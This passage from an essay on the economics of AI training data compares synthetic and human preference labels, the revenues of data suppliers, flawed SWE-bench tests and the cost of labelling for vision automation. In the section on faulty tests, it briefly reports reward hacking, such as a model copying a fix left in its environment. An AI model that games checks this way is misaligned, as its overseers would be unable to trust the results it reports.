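The experiment also used budgets of $200, $300 and $400. Each model first learned to imitate the better answers and then trained on the pairs with DPO. For 2,048 test prompts, another language model, gpt-oss-20b, compared the trained model's answers with reference answers. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which gpt-oss-20b chose the trained model's answer.

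Synthetic pairs brought most of their benefit within the first few hundred dollars spent, after which more pairs added little and sometimes did harm. When spending reached $1,000, Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, and the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the additional pairs contained little new information because the same two models produced them all.

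Human-labelled pairs had almost the opposite effect. In HelpSteer3, the best human set for helpfulness, annotators compared answers under explicit guidelines. Training on it hardly improved the models at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, it beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo.

On summarization, human pairs didn't match synthetic pairs for any of the three models. Llama reached a win rate of 59% with human pairs and 72% with synthetic ones. Qwen could already summarize fairly well before training, with a win rate of 41%. Its win rate fell to 20% after training on 230 human pairs and returned to its starting level only after about 6,000. With 12,000 human pairs, which cost $15,600, Qwen reached 53%, still below its best result with synthetic pairs.

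Combining the two sources didn't help either. Banerjee and colleagues tried spending 95% to 99% of the $13,000 on human pairs and the rest on synthetic ones. For Llama's summaries, every mixture did worse than the best result from either source alone.

Human data can also be bad. One dataset took its preferences from Reddit scores, so a joke could count as the better answer because more people had voted for it. Training on this dataset eventually left all three models less helpful than they had been before. Like the hashtags used to label complaints, these votes were plentiful, but people had cast them for another purpose.

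The human price is a weak point of the comparison because it comes from a different job than comparing two summaries. In a 2022 paper, crowd workers earned at least $60,000 in total for about 39,000 conversations in which they tried to provoke a model into harmful answers. Prices between $1.00 and $1.60 led to the same conclusions, but an expert can cost far more. A physician who charges $240 an hour and needs five minutes per pair would label only 650 pairs for $13,000.

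Price also doesn't fully explain the advantage of synthetic data. Most of the improvement in summarization came from the first $100 of synthetic data, which bought about half as many pairs as the largest human budget in the main comparison. This is probably because the generator had already learned to follow instructions, so the three models were imitating a trained assistant. The price of one or two cents leaves out the cost of that earlier training.

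Using a model as the judge may also have favoured synthetic data. A different model labelled the synthetic pairs, but language models can share biases, such as favouring long answers. Two of the researchers checked 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, the judge's choices matched theirs 72% and 76% of the time, and they agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summaries, they agreed with each other only 60% of the time, with a kappa of 0.21, so the summarization result depends on a judgement about which even two people on the same project often disagreed.

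All the synthetic pairs came from one small generator. A stronger generator might keep improving the models for longer, which would make generic human comparisons even worse value for money. Paying people is more likely to be worthwhile for tasks that a model can't yet do well.

### The market for expert data

Suppliers of that kind of work are growing fast. Mercor, founded in 2023, hires lawyers, doctors, researchers and other specialists to write and grade training material. Its gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* (July 2026). About 91% came from companies that make foundation models, the large general models behind chat assistants. Its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

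Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026), a Chinese account of the same documents. That would be about $410 million for the half-year. Mercor's annualized revenue, which projects current revenue over a full year, passed $2 billion in June, according to Riley's *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (2026). Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that annualized revenue had reached $3 billion by the end of October.

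Figures for other suppliers are less certain. Surge AI had revenue of about $1.2 billion in 2024, according to an interview with its founder cited by 硅星人Pro. Estimates of Scale AI's revenue that year differ. Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* quotes a Bloomberg figure of about $870 million, while the research firm SemiAnalysis puts it above $1.4 billion.

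Simulated workplaces have become a business. Ooak, a Paris startup that licenses companies' data and builds such environments, says its annualized revenue has passed $100 million (Shao, 2026, *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue*). Mercor bought Deeptune, whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications. Even Snorkel AI, which grew out of the software for combining labelling functions, now sells training data. It raised $350 million in September at a valuation of $3.5 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*).

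### Spending on data and on computing

*Feeding the machine* notes that there are no good statistics on what laboratories spend on data, but gives rough estimates from investors and industry insiders of over $10 billion in 2025, with about five companies accounting for most of it. Epoch AI, a research group, puts OpenAI's planned spending on computing in 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times its 2025 budget, which implies that OpenAI alone spent about $17 billion on computing in 2025.

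Epoch AI estimates from reported projections that Anthropic's expenses for 2025 totalled $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for computing used in research and training and $2.7 billion for running models for customers. That leaves $2.9 billion for staff, data and everything else. On these figures, data cost at most about 70% as much as research and training compute, and probably far less, because the $2.9 billion also covered salaries.

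Spending on computing has grown quickly since then. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Mercor's revenue from all its foundation-model customers was about $560 million over six months.

Zhu and Kang nevertheless argue that human data probably costs more than the computing used to train a leading model, but this depends heavily on which computing is counted. Epoch AI found that the final training run accounts for only a small share of what three AI companies spend on research computing, and much of the rest goes to experiments. Data could therefore easily cost more than one final run and still be a small part of a laboratory's budget. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue expects laboratories to eventually invest as much in data as in computing, but the growth in Anthropic's computing bill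 means that is a long way off.

### Tests that reject correct work

A faulty test can do more damage than a wrong label on a single example, because it may misjudge hundreds of attempts. The best evidence on how often tests are faulty comes from a public benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, rather than from tasks that laboratories bought. The benchmark consists of 500 programming tasks based on real problems in open-source software. Three engineers checked each task before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

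OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws. That rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed. The roughly 82 flawed tasks are 16% of the full set, and OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks.

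In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the task description, so a model could fix the problem and still fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. A model trained on such tasks would lose reward for correct work.

OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the published solutions from memory. It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. AI agents working with a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, while experienced engineers identified 249. The engineers were more than twice as likely to report tests that let incomplete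 work pass. If used in training, such tests would reward a model for incomplete solutions.

Evidence on purchased tasks comes mostly from interviews. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. For example, if an engineer carelessly leaves later versions of a program in the environment, the model can copy the fix from them. One researcher at an AI lab complained that many suppliers sell copies of websites that are too buggy to use for training. Several interviewees found managing experts harder than recruiting them, partly because contractors may secretly have a language model do the work.

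硅星人Pro reports that some Chinese developers now train models with and without a supplier's data to measure what the data adds, and that they have blacklisted suppliers whose data was poor. This comparison can catch problems that a reviewer misses, but the buyer pays for the extra training runs.

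## How label costs decide which systems get built

An AI laboratory can pay $300,000 for a copy of Slack because millions of people may use the model it trains there. A hospital or factory that wants a system for one task has far fewer users to share the cost, so it depends much more on labels that already exist.

### Answers that people already produce

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, a 2009 paper by the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, named speech recognition and translation as the biggest successes of machine learning in language, although both are much harder than sorting documents by subject. It attributed these successes to work that people already do every day. The European Union and news agencies translate documents, and broadcasters caption their programmes, so a system can learn from matched inputs and outputs that someone else has paid for. Hardly anyone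 marks the grammar of sentences as part of an ordinary job, so those labels had to come from skilled annotators, who were slow and expensive and often disagreed.

These free examples also replaced most of the hand-written rules in translation programs. Early programs relied on elaborate rules about grammar and meaning. By 2009, according to Halevy and colleagues, translation programs consisted mostly of huge tables of memorised phrases, and developers added general rules only where they helped, as with dates and numbers. Encoding knowledge by hand remained expensive, and Project Halo spent $10,000 per page to encode a chemistry textbook so that a program could reason with it.

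Predicting clicks is an even clearer case of free labels. If the shop emails an offer to 10,000 customers, it soon has 10,000 labels, because each customer either clicks or doesn't. These labels are well suited to predicting future clicks, but much less useful for predicting whether a customer will be glad to have received the offer, since some people click and are then disappointed.

Robotics has little ready-made training data. Millions of people fold towels every day, but they leave no record of how hard each finger pressed. A video shows the movements but not the forces, and a robot's hand isn't built like a person's. A developer usually has to pay someone to guide the robot, or build a simulator in which towels may not behave like real ones.

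The table compares some of the collections described earlier.

| Task | Where the answers came from | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | Any text | Trillions of tokens |
| Recognising things in web photographs | Web pages and user feedback | 375 million labels, about 20% of them wrong |
| Choosing an ImageNet category | Crowd workers | 1.28 million photographs |
| Finding diseases in chest X-rays | Radiologists' reports | 224,316 X-rays |
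| Labelling every pixel of a street scene | Trained annotators | 2,500 to 5,000 scenes |

Labels that come free as a by-product of other work help most when the alternative is paying for an expert's time. Without the radiologists' reports, the X-ray collection would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to label. ImageNet had no free labels but is still several times larger. Crowd workers could judge a photograph in about a second, so the labels were affordable. Street scenes have neither free labels nor quick ones, since nobody outlines cars and pavements in the course of other work, and doing so takes hours.

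Developers also need access to the labels that exist. Privacy rules restrict the use of X-ray reports in hospital archives. Svanberg, Li and colleagues point out in *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024) that much of the work people do by eye is not filmed, and that firms often treat the recordings they do have as secret. In one of their case studies, a manufacturer wanted to identify its parts from customers' photographs of broken ones. No outside company was likely to have enough labelled pictures of those parts.

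### Languages with little data

By-products are also much scarcer in some languages than in others. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) measures the volume of data in each language on Hugging Face, a website where people share datasets and models. The table compares each language's share of that volume with its share of pages in Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web, and its share of the world's speakers.

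| Language | Hugging Face datasets | Web pages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 57.4% | 42.1% | 18.5% |
| Japanese | 3.1% | 5.6% | 1.5% |
| Chinese | 1.0% | 5.6% | 14.3% |
| Spanish | 0.2% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Arabic | 0.2% | 0.7% | 4.1% |

Relative to its number of speakers, English has about 100 times as much data as Spanish. This overstates the gap, because datasets that combine several languages make up another 35% of the volume, and many of them presumably include Spanish. Most of the volume may also be raw text without hand-made labels. But Spanish and Arabic are among the ten largest groups on the site, and all languages outside those ten together make up less than 2% of the volume.

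Japanese has twice the share of data you'd expect from its number of speakers, so population can't be the main reason. Money probably matters more, since a rich country has more companies that can pay for datasets and more customers for what they build. The imbalance may be easing a little. English datasets account for 79.4% of all downloads to date but 67.6% of those in November 2025, while the share of datasets that mix English with other languages rose from 11.8% to 20.1%.

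### Is it worth automating the task?

Even when labels are available, the finished system has to save more than it costs. Svanberg and colleagues estimated when this is true for computer vision. They picked 414 tasks that people in American businesses do at least partly by looking, such as checking products for defects. The tasks came from O*NET, the US government's list of occupations and their tasks. They surveyed people who knew these jobs about how accurate a worker has to be, and used a learning curve to estimate how many images a system would need to match that accuracy. They then compared five years of the system's costs with five years of workers' pay.

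One example is a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year. Checking ingredients takes up about 6% of their work, so a camera that took over the whole job would save about $14,000 a year. Engineering the vision system would cost $1.77 million up front and $243,000 a year after that, so it is much cheaper for the bakers to keep checking the ingredients themselves.

Svanberg and colleagues found that firms could profitably automate 23% of vision tasks, measured by the pay that goes to them. Scale explains most of this figure. A firm with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9% of American firms, could automate less than a tenth of its vision work, and even a firm the size of Walmart would leave 15% to people. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, an article by members of the same team, cites a similar pattern in ordinary software, where 250 firms accounted for 85% of what American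 companies spent on developing their own software from 2009 to 2018.

In the study's tests, halving the price of data made more difference than most other changes, but no change to a single cost raised the share from 23% to more than 33%. With free data, free computing and only a small engineering team, the share reached 49%. So if only labels were free, people would still have done more than half of the vision work, measured by pay.

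That is strong evidence, at least in this model, that labels are not the main obstacle for ordinary firms. The model's weakest part is its learning curve. Error falls as the number of images raised to the power −0.12, so halving it takes about 320 times as many images. The data behind the curve also included no accuracies above 95%, but about 40% of the tasks need more than that. Small changes to the curve can therefore greatly change the estimated cost of the most demanding tasks, though several alternative curves gave similar overall results.

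### Letting a system do part of the work

A firm doesn't have to automate all of a task or none of it. In a later study, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, let each firm choose how accurate a system to build and leave the rest of the work to employees. Their cost formula is:

cost = F + c_D × D + c_T × M × T + c_I × I

F is the engineering cost, and each c is a price. D is the number of training images, M the number of weights in the network, T the number of training steps, and I the processor hours spent using the finished system.

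To find out how much accuracy this money buys, the researchers pretrained an image network on 500 ImageNet categories and fine-tuned it on tasks made from the other 500. They varied the number of categories from 2 to 500, the images per category from 13 to 1,300, the network's size, and the length of training. They then fitted a power law to the resulting 4,000 measurements, with separate terms for data, training steps and network size.

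They then had to convert accuracy into working time. They did this by treating a visual task as a reduction in uncertainty:

share of work saved = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_req)

H_task is the uncertainty before anyone looks, H_AI is the uncertainty left after the system answers, and H_req is the uncertainty left after a competent worker answers. If flour is equally likely to be fresh or spoiled, H_task is ln 2, or 0.693. If a baker's check leaves 0.10 and the system's leaves 0.25, the system saves (0.693 − 0.25) / (0.693 − 0.10), or 75%, of the time bakers spend checking flour.

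To set H_req, Li and colleagues surveyed 3,778 people familiar with the jobs, mostly in November 2023, about how often employees make mistakes in each task. Each task had at least five respondents, and the average was ten. The researchers used GPT-4o to estimate how many separate judgements each task involves and how many possible answers each has, then checked its estimates by hand.

The step from uncertainty to time is the most doubtful. It rests largely on experiments in which people took longer to react when they had more choices. A baker who has to confirm the system's uncertain answers may still need to walk over and open every bag. Li and colleagues cite a field experiment in which showing AI predictions to radiologists didn't always make their diagnoses more accurate.

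In the model, 10.8% of the pay for vision tasks is worth automating for a single firm, with full automation accounting for 2.4 percentage points and partial automation for 8.4. Over 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, because most firms are small.

### How much of the bill is for labels

Li and colleagues' appendix lets us separate the cost of labels from other costs, because it lists engineering at $3,486,000 over five years and each training image at $6.19. The image price is high because eight people judge every image and the firm collects and labels a new set six times a year, which makes 31 sets over five years. Assuming that $6.19 is the price for a system with one classifier, labelling an image once costs about 22 cents, or just under 3 cents per judgement.

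Suppose the bakery wants a system that tells fresh flour from spoiled. The largest training sets in the two-category experiments had 2,600 images.

| Over five years | Cost or value |
|---|---|
| Engineering | $3,486,000 |
| Labels for 2,600 images | $16,000 |
| Bakers' time spent checking ingredients | $65,000 |

The bakery could easily afford the labels but not the engineering, which costs over 50 times as much as the bakers' time. Labelling 25,000 images instead of 2,600 would cost another $139,000 and, according to the fitted curve, save only about two more percentage points of the work. The gain is small because the network already learned a lot about images in pretraining, and choosing between two categories doesn't take many more labelled images.

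Labels are a larger share of the cost when there are many categories. With 500 categories, a system trained on 25,000 images saves 35% of the work. One trained on 100,000 images, with a larger network and longer training, saves 75%. Its labels cost $619,000, or 15% of the combined cost of labels and engineering.

Labels can cost more than the engineering when experts have to supply them. If two physicians each read 2,600 lung scans once, at $14 per reading, the labels would cost $73,000. With eight physicians and a set renewed six times a year, they would cost $1.7 million a year, though no hospital is likely to do that. The price of an expert's label matters a great deal, but how often the labels go out of date can matter even more. A factory that changes its products every two months has to replace its labels much more often than a clinic looking for the same disease year after year.

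### Why the second study finds less

Li and colleagues found only about half as much worth automating as Svanberg and colleagues, even though Li's team also gave firms the option of partial automation, while Svanberg's counted only full replacement. That extra option should make automation more attractive, so the lower figure must come mainly from other assumptions.

Several of these raise the cost. The later study adjusts engineering costs for wage growth, which brings them to $3.5 million over five years, compared with about $2.9 million. It also assumes that systems are retrained six times a year instead of once, and that each judgement within a task needs a separate system. Inspecting a light truck involves about 20 judgements, such as whether there is enough oil, so it needs about 20 sets of labels. Frequent retraining is probably not the main reason for the drop. When Svanberg and colleagues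 tried retraining every two months, it made less difference than changing the required accuracy or the price of data or engineering.

The price of computing may matter more, but it's hard to determine. At the price Li and colleagues published, training a small two-category model costs about $190,000. Recalculating that price from the values they list raises the cost to more than $4 million. Those values include a processor speed of 4 trillion operations an hour. Svanberg and colleagues assume 4 trillion a second for a processor that costs the same per hour, which lowers the training cost to about $1,200. If the calculation used one of the higher figures, 10.8% is probably too low.

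Both studies also base their engineering costs on a single IBM project, which was for demand forecasting, not vision. A factory that buys a camera with suitable software installed would pay far less, and AI can now write much of the code for a custom system. If engineering has become much cheaper, labels make up a larger share of the total cost.

### When firms share a system

The results change completely if many firms can use the same system.

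| Who shares one system | Svanberg and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside the firm | 23% | 10.8% |
| All firms in the same narrow industry | not given | 96.7% |
| The whole US economy | 88% | 99.6% |

About 54 bakeries like the one in the example could together pay for $3.5 million of engineering and labels. The United States has far more bakeries than that, and all of them need to know whether flour has gone off. Sharing a system also spreads the cost of better labels, so most of the automation becomes full instead of partial. In Li and colleagues' model, full automation rises from 2.4% of pay for visual work to 95.8% when one system serves the whole economy. Even then, vision systems would take over work that accounts for less than 4% of all pay in the economy, because most work isn't visual.

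The near-100% figures are upper limits, because they assume that every firm signs up and that one system suits them all. Svanberg and colleagues give good reasons to expect less. A vendor would have to sell the system to thousands of firms, and the paper cites a 20% success rate for large software sales. O*NET also groups different work under one task, such as interpreting X-rays and ultrasound images, but a system that finds broken bones in X-rays may be useless for finding cancer with ultrasound.

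In their simulation, firms would automate a large share of vision work within a decade if sharing increased the number of workers each system covers by 20% a year. At 5% a year, this would take several decades.

Sharing a system requires data as well as customers. A supplier can build one good system for all bakeries only if some bakeries let it photograph their flour, and a firm may not want to help a system that its competitors will also use. Agreements to pool data can avoid this problem. Svanberg and colleagues mention one such agreement, which the chip maker NVIDIA organised among companies working on self-driving cars.

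### Reusing the same datasets

Researchers also have reason to avoid labelling their own data. They can download an existing dataset for free, while making a new one can take months. This helps explain why a small number of datasets get most of the use.

*We Need Improved Data Curation and Attribution in AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) reports that 83% of the datasets on Hugging Face had fewer than 100 downloads in 2024. On Zenodo, a general archive for research data, the share was 87%, and 0.18% of datasets had more than 10,000 downloads. Many of the little-used datasets may have served one experiment and been of little interest to anyone else, so low use doesn't always mean that a dataset is poor.

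Smaller fields show a similar pattern. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) looked at 204 papers about data from education, which used 172 datasets. Two thirds of those datasets had already appeared elsewhere. Four of the 20 most popular came from the same online tutoring system, and several others came from competitions. One dataset won a prize but appeared in only one paper. *LAND* (2026) studied data for neuromorphic systems, whose sensors and chips imitate parts of the nervous system. Most papers that introduced a new dataset cited only one other dataset, and citations went to a small group of the available datasets. Citations aren't the same as use, but they suggest that many researchers know only a few of the options.

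The datasets researchers favour change over time. According to *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), which covers papers from 22 conferences, use of ImageNet peaked in 2022. Papers introducing new datasets and tests have since become more common, with a strong focus on language models and complex reasoning. Researchers therefore have more to choose from, but this doesn't show that they spread their attention more evenly.

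Relying on a few datasets may also affect which methods researchers keep using. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reviews Koch and Peterson's argument that several approaches, including Bayesian networks and support vector machines, faded quickly after deep learning took off around 2014, partly because tests reward accuracy above everything else. Deep learning can usually gain accuracy from more data and computing, so a researcher who needs a publication is safest improving a method that already scores well. Such tests give a method little credit for needing few labels or explaining its decisions.

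This is plausible, but it's hard to separate from the simpler explanation that deep learning worked better. Support vector machines lost to it in products as well as on leaderboards, and companies building products could choose whatever worked. The argument is more convincing for tasks with few labels, where a leaderboard based on a million labelled photographs is little help in choosing a method.

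### Which jobs have tests

Tests need labels too, so someone has to choose which tasks to label. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* (2026) shows how uneven those choices have been. Mercor selected 29 public benchmarks that require a model to carry out work, not just answer questions. A language model matched every prompt to tasks on the O*NET list, and a task counted as covered if at least five prompts matched it.

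By this count, the benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, or 5%. Only 208 of 923 occupations have at least one covered task. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

| Job family | Occupations with a covered task |
|---|---|
| Computers and mathematics | 29 of 36 |
| Law | 5 of 7 |
| Business and finance | 33 of 48 |
| Office and administration | 21 of 51 |
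| Science | 15 of 60 |
| Education and libraries | 9 of 62 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 |

Mercor sells the kind of expert data that would fill these gaps, so it has an interest in finding them. Its count excludes benchmarks that the best models have already mastered, limits the number accepted for each job family, and starts from a list that Mercor itself calls incomplete, so the true coverage must be higher. Some of the gaps exist because many tasks in nursing or teaching involve being in a room with someone, and these benchmarks test software.

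A task was more likely to have a benchmark if employers spent more in total on its occupation. The benchmarks cover lawyers' tasks heavily but barely cover those of legal secretaries and court clerks, even though earlier research rated the tasks as similarly suited to AI.

The benchmark makers paid for lawyers, even though an hour of a lawyer's time costs several times as much as an hour of a legal secretary's, so tests of a secretary's work should be cheaper to make. Demand outweighed the cost of labels in this case, presumably because a model that can do a lawyer's work is worth much more.

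### Other reasons a system doesn't get built

Low demand and the cost of labels can also combine to keep a system from being built. Brookings cites small health clinics and diseases that mostly affect people with low incomes. An expert's label costs about the same whether a disease is common among rich patients or poor ones. A company can expect to earn that money back if the patients are rich, but the same cost may stop a project for poor patients, although the lack of paying customers could equally be the reason. Brookings suggests public funding for such cases, along with incentives to share data. Sharing would address the label cost directly, since ten small clinics might together have enough scans to train a system that none could train alone.

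Neither cost model includes legal liability. A hospital that is liable for every missed tumour may want a radiologist to look at each scan, however good the system is and however little its labels cost. That would reduce the savings, and so the amount worth spending on labels. Habit also matters, and Svanberg and colleagues cite older studies of how organisations resist change and workers resist automation.

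The cost of computing seems to be less of an obstacle for small systems. If Svanberg and colleagues' figure for processor speed is right, fine-tuning a small classifier costs less than labelling its images. But computing is a serious obstacle for a company that wants to pretrain its own large model, which is one reason so few companies do.

In two of the projects described earlier, the availability of data did determine the method. The US Navy researchers went from a deep network back to written knowledge because they lacked data. The project on court opinions could add a language model to its rules without first labelling thousands of opinions, because the model's developer had already paid to train it.

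### What general models change

A general model spreads the cost of its labels over everyone who uses it. Laboratories spent over $10 billion on data in 2025, by the rough estimates mentioned earlier. Divided evenly among the 18,797 tasks on the O*NET list, $10 billion comes to about $530,000 per task, less than a sixth of what a single firm pays to engineer one system in Li and colleagues' model. The money isn't divided evenly, and a good part of it goes on programming. But once a laboratory has paid for the data, another firm can use the model for another task without paying for any training labels.

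General models that follow written instructions remove some of the assumptions that made automation look expensive. One model might make all 20 judgements in a truck inspection, where separate models would need 20 sets of labels. When the inspection changes, a firm can rewrite the instructions instead of labelling everything again.

Svanberg and colleagues doubted that general models would replace specialised ones, for two reasons. They expected rising costs to slow the progress of general models, a prediction that has not held up well. They also expected developers to lack the data for many specialised tasks, which is still a somewhat persuasive reason. They thought language would need less customisation than vision, because language models transfer better between subjects and firms already store a lot of text.

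Even with no spending on data or computing, the system wouldn't save the bakery money. Svanberg and colleagues' cheapest version costs $165,000 to set up and $123,000 a year to maintain. That comes to about $720,000 over five years, or 11 times the value of the bakers' time. A baker could photograph a doubtful bag of flour with a phone and ask a chat model about it for almost nothing, but somebody would still have to look at every bag to find the doubtful ones.

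The parts manufacturer has more to gain. Without a training set, it could now give a general model its catalogue, with a few pictures of each part, and ask which part a customer's photograph shows. Before trusting the answers, though, it would want to test the model on real photographs of broken parts, which the model's developers don't have. Like the shop, the manufacturer would need around 860 of them. An employee who knows the parts could label that many in a day or so, but if customers send in only ten photographs a week, collecting them will take more than a year and a half.
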